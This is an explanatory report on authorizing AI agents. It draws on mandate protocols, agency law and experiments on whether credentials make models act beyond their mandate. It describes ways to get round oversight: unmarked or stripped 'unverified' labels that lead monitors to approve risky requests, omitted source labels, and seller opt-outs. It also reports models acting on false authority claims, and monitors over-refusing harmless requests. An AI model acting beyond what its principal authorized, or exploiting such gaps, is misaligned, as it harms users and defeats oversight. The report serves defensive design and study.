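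*Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (Kroehl, 2026) specifies the comparison in detail, with travel booking as an example. The sample mandate permits "read", "book" and "pay", and a sample set of constraints limits each transaction to 500 dollars and allows only two named websites. Suppose Ana's mandate followed this pattern with a limit of 400 euros. The insurance would pass, because the agent may pay, the website is on the list and the total is within the limit. A second transaction for a 390-euro hotel on the same website would also pass, because the limit applies to each transaction separately.

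The issuer of a mandate can tighten it by adding grants. A grant covers one type of action under stated conditions, such as buying a return ticket from one seller for up to 400 euros. The issuer marks each grant as "allow", "hold" or "forbid". A verifier returns "permit" if the action matches the type and conditions of an "allow" grant, "pending" if it matches those of a "hold" grant, and "deny" otherwise.

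If insurance were a separate type of action in Ana's grants and none of them covered it, the verifier would have to return "deny". Kroehl rules out "pending" for such actions, explaining that "silence in a mandate is not a route to authorization." The insurance would wait for Ana's decision only if she had thought of it when she signed and put it on hold.

Kroehl allows the principal, or another party whose key the mandate lists, to overrule a denial by signing an approval for that one transaction. The verifier takes the approver's key from the mandate, so the orchestrator cannot approve its own request by supplying a key with the request. The record must also show that the permission came from this later approval and not from the original mandate.

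*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) also requires the agent to refuse by default. The user signs a list of permitted operations on named resources before the agent starts, and the agent must refuse everything else. When a request falls outside the list, the agent may pause and ask the user to sign a "micro-receipt" for that one action. Nelson warns that a malicious operator could send so many of these signing requests that the user stops reading them, and recommends a minimum interval between them.

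Before the user signs, the agent can also rehearse the task in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to real accounts, while software records what the agent tries to use. A realistic rehearsal of Ana's trip would reach seat selection, which she could then include in what she signs. The rehearsal could also show that the agent tries to save her passport.

Nelson's draft comes closest to dealing with the orchestrator's message itself. The user can list trusted sources of instructions, and the verifier must reject an action that came from any other source. But the verifier checks this only if the action carries a label naming its source, so software can avoid the check by omitting the label. The check could also be too strict. If Ana listed only herself, it might block the 362-euro flight because the orchestrator chose it.

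Under another of Nelson's rules, an orchestrator must pass on strictly less authority than it received, so it cannot delegate permission for a single action. Ana would have to authorize something besides the ticket purchase before her assistant could delegate that purchase to the booking subagent.

Nelson bans ordinary language from the fields that define permissions, because a phrase like "manage email" does not specify a definite set of operations. Kroehl recommends a field that states the mandate's purpose in ordinary language, such as "Travel booking on behalf of principal", for use in audit logs. Kroehl's verification steps do not compare an action with this stated purpose, but a language model might still take "travel booking" to cover insurance and hotels. The orchestrator could then base its appeal to the spirit of the mandate on words that Ana signed.

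### Requests that no verifier sees

These protocols govern actions that an agent submits to a verifier. The orchestrator's message reaches the booking subagent as ordinary text, and the subagent can carry out some of the requests without submitting anything.

Here, an action is guarded if a verifier will block it unless the agent presents a mandate that covers it, and unguarded if the subagent's own access is enough. Buying the ticket is guarded when the seller requires AP2 mandates. Searching for hotel prices and saving a passport to a traveler profile are both unguarded when the booking platform asks only for the subagent's credentials. The search could not do Ana lasting harm, but saving the passport could, so the lack of a guard does not show that an action is safe.

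Whether an order is checked against a mandate can depend on the seller. The *AP2 Mandates Extension* (2026) to the Universal Commerce Protocol, an online shopping protocol, requires mandates to complete a checkout once the seller and the agent's platform have both agreed to use the extension. A seller that doesn't support mandates can return the error `mandates_not_supported`, and AP2 then lets the agent use a checkout designed for people. A subagent with a web browser and Ana's card number could complete that checkout itself and add the insurance, and no software would compare the order with her mandate.

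*Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* examines failures of this kind, in which every component works as designed but the system still takes an action the user did not authorize. It is an editor's draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body. One of its principles is that a permission is only a recommendation if nobody evaluates it at the moment of action. The limits in Ana's mandate have this weakness when the subagent saves her passport, because no software checks them.

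Bucci and colleagues also report a case from a deployed system that closely resembles an add-on request. The system signed the authorization and the request to act as two separate documents, and an attacker attached a different request to a valid set of permissions. The fix was a single signature over both documents. AP2's hashes similarly connect the approval, order and payment for a purchase. This fix cannot help with the stored passport unless the booking platform starts to require an authorization for it.

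The subagent could also close the gap by checking every request itself. AP2 assigns verification to the merchant, the credential provider, the network and the processor. In its terms, the booking subagent is at most a shopping agent, which presents mandates to others. Kroehl's rules apply to any system that receives a request from an agent and evaluates the mandate before acting, which could include the booking subagent. Nelson requires the agent to check the user's receipt before it takes any action. Under either Kroehl's or Nelson's draft, the subagent would have to refuse to save the passport unless Ana had signed for it.

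Checking every action has drawbacks. Nelson's rule applies to reading as well as writing, so the subagent would have to refuse the free seat and even the hotel search unless Ana had listed them. The check also depends on the software that runs it. Nelson acknowledges that compromised agent software could show the verifier a fake receipt, receive an approval and then ignore the limits. He proposes also enforcing those limits in the computer's operating system and hardware.

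Before the subagent can check a request, it also has to work out which action the request describes. Kroehl's verifier takes an action as structured data, with a verb and a fixed set of fields. The orchestrator wrote "add travel insurance" in plain language, so a language model will probably have to translate it into that format. If the model records the insurance as part of the ticket purchase, the verifier's deterministic code will compare the wrong action with Ana's terms and permit it.

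## What agency law says about acts beyond a written authority

If a language model misfiles the insurance as part of the ticket and the seller accepts the order, someone must later decide whether Ana has to pay for the insurance. Courts have long faced the same question about employees, brokers and lawyers who had permission for one transaction and entered into another. They apply agency law, which determines when one person's acts bind another. The closest human equivalent of a mandate is a power of attorney, a signed document that authorizes someone to act for the signer.

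Lawyers disagree about how to read such permissions. Some ask what the principal was trying to achieve, while others keep closely to the words.

### Steps that go with the task

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out rules that American courts often follow, although they are not legislation. An agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the act done. That belief must be based on what the principal has communicated to the agent.

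Section 2.02 of the Restatement, as Open Casebook reproduces it, extends actual authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". The casebook illustrates the range with a mechanic who agrees to repair a car's brakes. The owner doesn't have to approve the use of a half-inch socket or which way the mechanic turns it. A mechanic who opens a laboratory to develop new braking technology is at the other extreme.

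The rule exists because principals could not use agents efficiently if agents had only the authority spelled out for them, according to Core2Learn's *Chapter 21 Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency*. Describing every duty would take too much effort, and outsiders would be reluctant to deal with the agent.

Ana's free seat is like the socket because the seller won't sell the ticket without it. A human travel agent with her instructions would therefore have actual authority to choose one.

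Whether the agent has authority to buy the insurance depends on how broadly we state Ana's objective. Insurance is not necessary to get a ticket, but it helps if her objective is a trouble-free trip to Lisbon, as do a hotel and a taxi from the airport. The Restatement narrows this choice by tying authority to what the principal communicated. Ana communicated a ticket, a seller, a price limit and a date. An agent can reasonably infer from these that she intends to travel, but has much less basis to infer that she has handed over the rest of the planning. Even if we read her objective broadly, saving her passport for future trips does not help with this one.

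An agent's motive can also take away authority that the words seem to give. Leow's *Attribution and Agency* quotes the UK Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Philipp v Barclays Bank*, which endorsed the rule that an agent has authority only to act honestly in the principal's interests. The Restatement separately forbids agents to take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's transactions, unless the principal consents. A human agent who added insurance to earn a secret commission would breach that duty, even if the principal might have wanted the policy.

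### Why courts read powers of attorney strictly

English courts have read formal documents more narrowly. In *Reckitt v Barnett Pembroke and Slater Ltd* (1929), an attorney with power to draw cheques on his principal's bank account used that power to pay his own debts. A majority of the Court of Appeal allowed this because of the wording of a letter the principal had written to his bankers. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, reversed the decision. It held that courts must construe a power of attorney strictly, and that an attorney cannot give away the principal's property without a clear power to do so.

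The law treats borrowing similarly. In *Bryant, Powis, and Bryant, Limited v Quebec Bank* (1893), the Privy Council required an express power to borrow. *Secretarial practice*, a handbook for company secretaries, says that anyone who wants to lend to an attorney without risk must find the power "indisputably expressed" in the document.

In *Jacobs v Morris* (1902), an agent held a power of attorney that let him buy goods for the principal's business but not borrow money. He told a lender that he could borrow, and the lender relied on his word without reading the power of attorney. The court held that the loan did not bind the principal. A subagent that buys insurance on the orchestrator's word has less excuse than this lender, because it has already read the mandate.

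A stated purpose can narrow a power. In *Danby v Coutts* (1885), which *Secretarial practice* also summarizes, the principal stated in the document that he was going abroad and wanted someone to act in his absence. The operative words did not repeat this limit, but the court held that the power lasted only while he was away. A purpose field in a mandate, such as the "travel booking" line in Kroehl's draft, could likewise restrict what the agent may book, but it would not authorize hotels and insurance.

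The strict approach still allows the seat, since courts accept powers that a document gives by necessary implication. It therefore gives the same result as section 2.02 for most of Ana's requests, but differs on requests like the insurance, which are useful but not necessary. A good reason to prefer the strict reading for these is that a power of attorney, like Ana's mandate, is written for strangers who know the principal only through the document. They can't interpret a short instruction in light of years of working together, as an employee could.

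### Why apparent authority has to come from the principal

A seller usually cannot see what a principal has privately told an agent. Agency law protects the seller through apparent authority. Under section 2.03 of the Restatement, an agent can bind the principal if a third party reasonably believes the agent has authority and that belief is traceable to the principal's own words or conduct. If a shop owner puts an employee behind the till, customers can assume the employee may sell the goods, even if the owner has privately told the employee not to.

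Apparent authority requires a representation by the principal. Otherwise, anyone could bind anyone else by confidently claiming to act for them. Hill Dickinson's *Court finds fraudster did not have apparent authority to contract* (2025) describes a 2025 case in which a buyer of aircraft engines paid a fraudster instead of the seller, then argued that the fraudster had apparent authority to act for the seller. The court rejected the argument under this rule.

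A principal who knows what an agent is doing and does not object can be liable for the agent's acts. In the Court of Appeal case *Giwa v JNFX Ltd* (2025), a currency broker dealt with a Mr Mervyn, who used a JNFX email address and called himself the company's Head of Global Markets. Malhotra (2025), in *Court Of Appeal Finds PSP Liable For Deceitful Representations Made By Agent*, explains that JNFX's directors were copied on emails and did not object, and that one of them confirmed the business relationship directly to the broker. The court held JNFX liable on the last of ten contracts and left the other nine for trial.

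JNFX pointed to a footer in Mervyn's emails saying that only a signed written instrument could bind the company. The judges noted that the footer was in small grey type and would not assume that the broker had read it. A booking subagent could hardly claim not to have read a mandate, because it has to read the full text to check the signature.

In *Giwa*, the broker had no duty to investigate Mervyn's authority unless he had reason to doubt it, and JNFX had honored earlier contracts. Fountain Court's *Tacking fraud a duty of inquiry or a duty if on inquiry* (2026) describes a similar rule for banks from *Philipp*. A bank can carry out a clear instruction from an agent with apparent authority, but if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the agent is trying to defraud the customer, it must verify the instruction before paying. A bank that pays without doing so may not charge the customer's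 account.

A duty that depends on suspected fraud would not arise if the orchestrator were over-eager but honest. But the insurance request fails before that duty becomes relevant, because nothing Ana has shown the subagent suggests that the orchestrator may buy insurance for her.

### *Armagas* and *First Energy*

Some agents admit that they cannot approve a deal themselves but claim that the principal has approved it. Two leading English cases on such claims had opposite results.

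In *Armagas Ltd v Mundogas* (House of Lords, 1986), Mundogas was selling a ship and had authorised its chartering manager, Mr Magelssen, to agree to a straightforward sale. The buyers wanted the ship only if Mundogas would hire it back for three years. Magelssen had no authority to agree to that and knew he would never get it. A broker offered him "a piece of the ship" and falsely told the buyers that Magelssen had obtained special permission. Magelssen signed the three-year charter, and the conspirators kept it secret from Mundogas's chartering department.

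Freight rates then fell. Mundogas, which believed it had a 12-month charter, tried to return the ship in April 1982, and the buyers' company sued for breach of the three-year charter. The trial judge held that Magelssen had no authority to agree to that charter but did have apparent authority to report that Mundogas had approved it. The Court of Appeal reversed this decision, and the House of Lords unanimously upheld the reversal.

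Lord Keith wrote the only full opinion. He held that the buyers needed a representation from Mundogas's responsible management, but they had relied on the broker's lie. He adopted the Court of Appeal's argument that the trial judge had drawn an odd distinction. If an agent cannot bind the principal by saying "I have authority", it would be surprising if the agent could do so by saying "I went back and got authority".

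The buyers also argued that Magelssen's genuine authority to sell covered what he had done, since the false promise of a charter was just an improper way of making the sale. Lord Keith replied that a sale tied to a three-year charter was a transaction "of a wholly different character" from a simple sale. This is close to Ana's case, because Magelssen's permission for one transaction did not extend to the one he attached to it.

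In *First Energy v Hungarian International Bank* (1993), a company sought long-term finance from the bank. It dealt with Mr Jamison, the senior manager of the bank's Manchester branch, and knew that he couldn't approve the loan. He sent a letter implying that his superiors had agreed. They had not, but the Court of Appeal read the letter as an offer and held the bank to it. Magrath (1993), in *An agent's apparent authority*, reports that Lord Justice Steyn reasoned that the law should protect the reasonable expectations of honest people. Steyn thought any other result would ignore how banks and their business customers actually negotiate.

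Leow points out that an agent who says "I approved the deal" does not bind the principal, but one who says "I got approval for the deal" may, though the two situations differ little. The best explanation is how each principal had presented its agent's role. The bank had made Jamison a branch manager, and branch managers normally pass on head office's decisions. Mundogas had not presented Magelssen as the person who would report its approval of unusual charters, and the buyers themselves thought such a deal was outside the usual authority of someone in his position.

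The Privy Council's decision in *Kelly v Fraser* (2012), which IndiaCorpLaw's *Ostensible authority and estoppel* (2012) discusses, supports this explanation. Lord Sumption confirmed that agents do not acquire authority merely by claiming it. But if a company arranges its business so that employees who cannot approve a transaction are the ones who tell outsiders about approvals, the company is bound by what they report.

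*First Energy* remains controversial. Watts, in *Some Wear and Tear on Armagas v Mundogas*, describes a conflict between people who never agreed to a transaction and people who reasonably trusted an intermediary to report the principal's agreement. He defends the requirement that the principal have presented the agent as having authority.

Scholars also disagree about the remedy. Sarah Worthington has argued that a bank in this position should often compensate the customer only for losses caused by relying on the false report, and a High Court judge followed her in 2019. Leow replies that apparent authority prevents the principal from denying the agent's statement, so the customer is entitled to the whole deal. If the orchestrator did have authority to report Ana's approvals, she would be bound by the insurance policy on Leow's view, but might owe only the insurer's wasted costs on Worthington's.

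An orchestrator's add-on request usually resembles *Armagas*. Ana authorised a ticket, and the orchestrator has added a different purchase. She has not told the subagent to rely on the orchestrator to report later approvals. The subagent has also read her limits, and Lord Keith held that general apparent authority can never arise where the outsider knows that the agent's authority excludes that type of transaction. The orchestrator's claim is even weaker than Magelssen's, because it describes the purchase as "in the spirit of what Ana wants" without saying that she was asked.

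Some arguments favor the orchestrator. Ana chose this assistant and benefits from using it, much as a bank benefits from a branch manager. Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that people who act through agents should not escape the consequences of that choice. The case could also be closer to *First Energy* if Ana's mandate stated that her assistant may relay her later approvals, or if she had repeatedly honored similar purchases that the same seller made on the assistant's word. Lord Keith accepted that statements and dealings of this kind can create apparent authority.

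### Approval after the fact

Suppose the subagent buys the insurance anyway, and Ana sees the 38-euro charge on her statement and decides to keep the policy. Lawyers call this ratification. Once a principal approves an agent's unauthorized act, it has the same legal effect as if the agent had had authority from the start. Ana could ratify through conduct, such as making a claim on the policy. But she must know the material facts, so her silence does not count as approval if she never notices the charge.

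The possibility that Ana will approve later does not give the subagent authority to act now. Under the Restatement, actual authority is determined "at the time of taking action", and an agent has a duty to act only within that authority. A guess that Ana will approve is not a reasonable belief that she already has. If she refuses, someone has to cancel the policy or absorb the cost. Some acts also can't be undone. Ana can refuse to pay for the insurance, but by the time she objects to the stored passport, a thief may have copied it.

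Some powers of attorney include a clause that ratifies the attorney's acts in advance, to avoid this problem. In *Midland Bank v Reckitt* (report available at uniset.ca), a solicitor whose power of attorney had such a clause fraudulently drew fifteen cheques on his client's account for his own purposes. The House of Lords still held the bank that collected the cheques liable to the client. A mandate with a line approving "anything in the spirit of this purchase" would be open to similar disputes.

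### Who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions

Payment rules divide the loss differently from the cases on contracts. A legal alert on Mondaq summarizes how existing US law would treat payments by AI agents:

- Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumer accounts. If the consumer gave an agent credentials to make payments, the law presumes that a transfer was authorized, even if the agent did more than the consumer intended.
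- Regulation Z covers consumer credit cards. A payment is authorized if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. The consumer can still dispute goods or services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed, and in practice the merchant then bears the loss.
- Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code covers commercial payment orders and all wire transfers. A bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the payment order generally binds the customer, even if nobody authorized it.

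An American user in Ana's position would therefore have a weak claim against her bank if the insurance was paid for from her current account. The bank would need to show only that she had given the agent her credentials and had not told the bank that she had withdrawn the agent's permission, even if the mandate did not cover insurance. It is less clear how this applies to a payment credential that works for a single checkout. She could dispute the purchase more easily if it was made with a credit card.

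It is unsettled whether she could recover the money from the company that provides the agent. According to the alert, courts will probably decide such disputes case by case, based on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. In its example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets all the user's stated criteria but allows only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. Reading a mandate by its purpose can therefore count against an agent that followed every written term.

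Card companies are adding their own rules. Visa requires providers of agent payments to verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that reflect the scope of the delegation and keep records. According to the alert, complying with these rules does not protect a provider from a customer's claim that the agent exceeded its authority.

American Express plans to cover some of these losses. ABC Money quotes its promise to protect eligible cardholders "in the future" from charges caused by an AI agent's error. The cardholder must have authorized a registered agent, and the agent must have sent American Express the cardholder's authenticated purchase intent. Cardholders must first start a return with the merchant where possible. Claims may not be available where the intent is "subjective or non-verifiable", and the company gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. It has not yet published the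 full terms. Its framework for recording intent, released on 13 October, had no live integrations.

This exclusion gives principals a reason to sign precise terms. "One return ticket from this seller for at most 400 euros" is verifiable, so an insurance policy that Ana never asked for looks like an error the company intends to cover. If she had signed "book me a really nice trip", her agents would have had more freedom, and she would have trouble proving that the insurance was an error.

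### Where software agents differ from human agents

The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons. The orchestrator and the booking subagent are software, so they cannot owe Ana legal duties or pay her damages. A court would look instead at the companies that run them and at those companies' contracts with her. The software is therefore free of a restraint on human agents, since a human agent may have to compensate people who relied on authority the agent did not have.

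The subagent also differs from the buyers in *Armagas* and the company in *First Energy* because it works for Ana, while they were outsiders making a contract with the principal. If it were a person whom the orchestrator had properly appointed, the Restatement would treat it as Ana's agent too. It would have to stay within its actual authority and follow lawful instructions from Ana and anyone she had designated. She may well have designated the orchestrator to choose a flight, but probably not to enlarge the permission she had given it. Apparent authority could help a seller enforce a sale against Ana, but it gives much less support to someone working for her who wants to go beyond her instructions.

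Asking the principal has also become easier. The buyers in *Armagas* argued that they could not reasonably have obtained confirmation from Mundogas in the time available, and Lord Keith called the difficulty irrelevant. A subagent can often message Ana within seconds, which weakens any argument for relying on the orchestrator because she is hard to reach. She may be asleep or on a plane and not answer right away, but buying travel insurance can usually wait a few hours, and the subagent can buy the ticket in the meantime.

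## Experiments on whether credentials make models accept more

The booking subagent has no permission under agency law to store Ana's passport, but its language model may store it anyway, and her valid mandate for the ticket may make this more likely.

To test this, let A be an action that a mandate covers and B an add-on request. We can measure credibility transfer as

T = P(B | valid mandate for A) − P(B | no mandate),

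where each term is the chance that the model performs B when it receives the request for B in the same words. If a subagent saved Ana's passport in 30 of 100 trials without her mandate and in 50 of 100 trials with it, T would be 20 percentage points.

T could also be negative. A mandate's valid signature may lead a model to trust the sender and accept more requests, but the mandate also lists limits that the model can compare with each request. A model given a mandate for "one return ticket" may therefore be more likely to refuse a request to store a passport.

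A test of T needs control trials. Some should replace the mandate with unrelated text that is equally long and technical, because a model may react to the look of a credential regardless of what it permits. Others should include a mandate that does cover B, to confirm that the model acts when it has permission. The starting rate also matters, because a model that performs B in 98% of trials without a mandate can rise by at most two percentage points.

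If T is positive, every extra case of B would be an action Ana has not authorized. A positive T would not prove that the model reasons badly about her wishes, since a genuine mandate is some evidence of them.

As of early October 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured T. *Agent Approval Laundering* (2026) studies a related problem, in which an approved step has effects beyond what was approved. It holds the approved step fixed and measures whether the record of the approval covers everything the step sets in motion, but it doesn't test whether seeing that record makes a model more willing to go further. Other researchers have tested credentials for the requested action itself, unverified claims of permission, and proof of an agent's identity.

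### Credentials for the requested action

Models respond to credentials they see only as text. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models synthetic tasks, each with a protected action such as paying an expense claim. A message from another agent claimed that the action was justified, for example because someone had approved the expense. The model could request the action, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing.

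Each task had two versions, one in which the claim was true and one in which it was false. The model received the same text in both and had no way to look up the truth.

One experiment compared unsigned claims with claims that came with authenticated delegation, a notice to the model that the sender had a verified identity and delegated authority. It covered 24 tasks, and two models passed the researchers' validity checks. When the claims were false, adding the credential raised the rate at which the models chose the protected action by 33.3 to 41.7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by 33.3 to 37.5 points for Nemotron 3 Super.

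The rates rose about as much on true claims as on false ones, and the gap between the two stayed within 4.2 points. The design made this almost inevitable, because the text was identical in both versions and gave the models no clue to which was true. The result does show that the credential made the models more willing to act, whether or not the claim was true.

This does not establish T. The treatment combined the sender's identity with authority, so we cannot tell which of the two caused the rise. The authority also covered the protected action itself. In Ana's case, the equivalent would be an orchestrator that shows a mandate for insurance and then asks for insurance, which should make a good subagent more willing to buy it. The experiment shows that a credential can strongly affect a model's decision, but not that a model will apply a credential for one action to another.

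Zhu and colleagues then tested cues that gave no permission to act, using 60 different tasks and three models. The table shows how often each model chose the protected action when the claim was false.

| Cue shown with the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nemotron 3 Super | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Wording that asserts authority | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Verified identity of the sender | 0% | 0% | 98.3% |
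| Out-of-date or out-of-scope credential | 0% | 0% | 46.7% |
| Metadata with no bearing on authority | 0% | 83.3% | 95.0% |

A verified identity had no consistent effect. Llama's acceptance rate was already so close to 100% that it could hardly rise, while Claude's stayed at zero under every cue. Authenticated delegation had moved Claude's rate by at least 33 points, so Claude's acceptance may depend on authority rather than identity, although the two experiments used different tasks.

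A verified identity reduced the rate at which Nemotron acted on false claims from 50% to zero, and on true ones from 56.7% to zero, so it became less likely to act, not better at recognizing false claims. Metadata with no bearing on authority raised its rate to 83.3%. A real mandate is full of keys, dates and field names, and a model like this could react to the format alone, so a test of T needs a control with unrelated technical text.

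### Credentials that do not fit the request

Ana's mandate is valid but does not cover insurance, so the closest cue is the out-of-date or out-of-scope credential. Compared with showing no credential, it reduced Llama's rate on false claims by about 52 points and Nemotron's by 50, and left Claude's at zero. If we used this comparison to estimate T, the estimate would be negative for Llama and Nemotron and zero for Claude.

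Several things count against that reading. The researchers combined out-of-date and out-of-scope credentials in one treatment, so we don't know which defect Llama responded to. Nemotron's rate also fell to zero when it was given a verified identity with no stated defect, so its drop may have nothing to do with scope. And Ana's mandate, unlike a stale credential, has no defect, so the subagent would discover the problem only by comparing the mandate with the request for insurance. Even with the defective credential, Llama chose the protected action almost half the time.

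Zhu and colleagues also varied the proof of authorization in ten ways, covering its scope, its dates, its reuse and the independence of its signers. They tested four models on 30 tasks and counted an effect as replicated only if it was large in at least three models. Only replaying an old proof met this standard. It reduced requests for the protected action by 73.3 points in GPT-5.4, 40.0 in Claude, 33.3 in Nemotron and 3.3 in Llama.

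Wrong scope did not qualify, and the paper gives no separate figure for it. The effect may have been absent, small, or large in only one or two models. The missing figure matters for add-on requests because the insurance differs from the ticket in scope, not date. A subagent that reliably detects an expired mandate may still fail to detect that a current one is for something else.

### Requests and completed actions

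T counts actions the model performs, but many experiments record only the actions a model requests. Zhu and colleagues recorded both in a study of invalid proofs that used 240 false claims for each model. The model first decided whether to request the protected action. Software between the model and the tool then checked the proof before allowing the action.

| Model | Requested the action | Completed the action |
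|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column were inevitable, because the software rejected every invalid proof and the models had no other route to the tool. The requests column is more informative, and it shows that two models requested the action in more than half of the cases. Some of those requests may have been excusable, because a model can read a date or a scope but only the tool can detect a cryptographic fault.

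In Ana's case, T can therefore differ between requests and completed actions. If the seller checks each line of the order against her mandate, it will reject the insurance even if the orchestrator persuaded the subagent. The passport has no such protection if the booking platform checks only the subagent's own credentials. Anything that makes the subagent more likely to try to store it would then lead to more stored passports.

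After each of 257 refusals by the software, the researchers gave the model an authoritative statement of the facts and let it choose again. It took a safe step every time. This shows that the models could use correct information once they had it, but not that they would have looked for it.

A proof check also depends on who controls the signing keys. In an experiment that tested only Llama, the software completed none of the false claims when too few signers were compromised to satisfy the signing policy, and all of them when enough were. Stricter policies can also keep models from acting on true claims. When any two of three signers had to agree, Claude acted on only 0.8% of true claims.

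Llama's behaviour varied too much across experiments for a single figure to describe it. It chose the protected action for 98.3% of unsigned false claims, 54.2% of false claims with invalid proofs and none of the claims with too few signers. The experiments used different prompts and rules, and Llama was the only model to pass the behavioural checks required for the signer experiment. We might likewise learn little about one booking system from another's value of T.

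### What happens when a claim loses its "unverified" label

The wording of a message seems to matter more than the path it took. Zhu and colleagues sent identical final messages through different arrangements of agents, and none of the 27 comparisons showed a large effect. When the agents in between could rewrite the message, GPT-5.4's rate of completed actions on false claims differed by as much as 33 points between two arrangements, though the direction of the difference was not the same for all models.

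One thing that rewriting can remove is a warning that nobody has verified a claim. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested this on monitors, which are language models that approve or refuse actions proposed by other agents. Hu wrote 40 risky requests, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard. Each would be legitimate with verified authorization. The monitor saw each request under four conditions:

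- without any claim of authorization;
- with a statement that the action was authorized, attributed to a planning agent and marked as unverified;
- with the same statement but neither the attribution nor the mark;
- with the statement marked as verified.

The "verified" mark was only a word in the text, without a signature. The table gives approval rates for five of the eleven monitors. Hu used the probability the model assigned to approving for the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and the share of approvals in repeated runs for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini.

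| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | No mark | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |

Without the mark, approval rose from 5% to 60% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 9% to 98% in Qwen2.5-14B. Another monitor, Qwen2.5-3B, did not use the mark in the first place. Its approval rose from 4% with no claim to 99% with a claim that the text called unverified.

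The last two columns matter most for credibility transfer. On these requests, the open-weight monitors approved a bare claim almost as often as one marked verified, and the approval rates differed by about six points at most. If the booking subagent behaves like this, the orchestrator's own assertion may cause most of the harm, and Ana's mandate could add very little. T would be small because the subagent already accepted too much without a credential.

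The "verified" mark had slightly more effect on requests that were plainly harmful. On WildGuard, a set of 754 harmful prompts, the average approval rate across nine monitors was 15.6% with no claim, 29.8% with an unmarked claim and 36.5% with a verified one. On 250 unsafe tool requests from a set called ATBench, the rates were 53.0%, 73.5% and 76.4%.

Ana's orchestrator will probably send its own add-on requests to the subagent without marking them as unverified, and Hu's monitors accepted unmarked claims far too readily. Software could add the mark before the model reads the message, but the mark's wording would matter. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-14B approved 16% of requests marked "unverified" and 87% of those marked "requester-reported". Telling the subagent that the insurance was the orchestrator's idea may therefore be too weak a warning.

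### Summaries and the cost of caution

A warning also has to still be present when the model makes its decision. Hu built a chain with no attacker, in which one model proposed an action, a second summarized the proposal, a third shortened it for storage, and a monitor decided whether to approve it. Hu tested three monitors, which approved between 0% and 5% of risky requests when they could see the original warning and 57% to 81% after the chain had processed the text.

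Most of the loss probably occurred in storage. In separate tests of each step, five summarizing models dropped the warning's meaning in 10% to 13% of their outputs overall, while the five models that shortened text for storage dropped it in 36% to 90%. Even when Hu used a summarizer that preserved the warning's wording 98% of the time, two monitors approved 43% and 48% of risky requests. The summaries often presented the authorization as the main point and moved the warning to the end.

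A subagent that has checked Ana's mandate could make the opposite mistake. It might note "mandate verified" next to the five requests, and a later step might shorten this to "verified: ticket, seat, insurance, saved card". The label would then cover requests that nobody verified. Hu studied only the loss of a negative label, but in both cases the subagent has to keep each label attached to the right claim.

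Before the chain processed the text, the monitors rejected 47%, 57% and 100% of a set of 16 harmless requests. Afterwards they rejected none. They went from refusing too much to approving too much without getting better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. For Ana, refusing too much might mean no free seat and therefore no ticket.

Hu also instructed the monitors to accept only verified authorization. The instruction removed the effect of the missing mark in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B but increased it in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-3.1-8B began to refuse many harmless requests even when they carried verified authorization. The monitors in the main test were mostly small or older models, including nine open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. A current frontier model might respond differently.

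### When proof of identity is true but irrelevant

A subagent can verify an orchestrator's identity and still receive a bad request from it. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied trust in the reverse direction, where an orchestrator decides which subagents to believe and allow to act. In each task, the orchestrator had four subagents, one of which the researchers had given a risky goal. The orchestrator saw a label naming the model each subagent supposedly ran on.

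The labels seemed to make a large difference. The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the labels correctly showed which subagents came from its own model family, and in 74.6% when the researchers reversed them. With reversed labels, the risky response determined what the system did in 25.3% of tasks, up from 18.1%. But in the paper's examples, the set of subagents changes along with the label, so the label may not explain the whole difference.

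When another subagent contradicted the risky response, orchestrators still acted on the risky one in 72.0% of cases, averaged across 16 systems. The terms of Ana's mandate similarly contradict a request for insurance, and a model could read them and still act on the request.

One defense the researchers tested was identity attestation, in which software checked that each subagent ran on the model its label named and confirmed this to the orchestrator. They also tried hiding the subagents' identities. Both tests used one orchestrator model, Minimax-M3, in three harnesses (programs that connect a model to its tools and to other agents). The scores below rate the harm left at the end of a task from 0 to 100.

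| Harness | No defense | Identities attested | Identities hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 24.1 | 18.1 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 16.9 | 14.4 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 23.4 | 22.1 |

Attestation was associated with more harm in all three harnesses. Mao and colleagues say this is because proof of identity makes the label more credible. The risky subagent did run on the model named on its label, but this had no bearing on its goal. Ana's mandate could mislead the booking subagent in the same way, because it proves something true about the ticket that is irrelevant to the passport.

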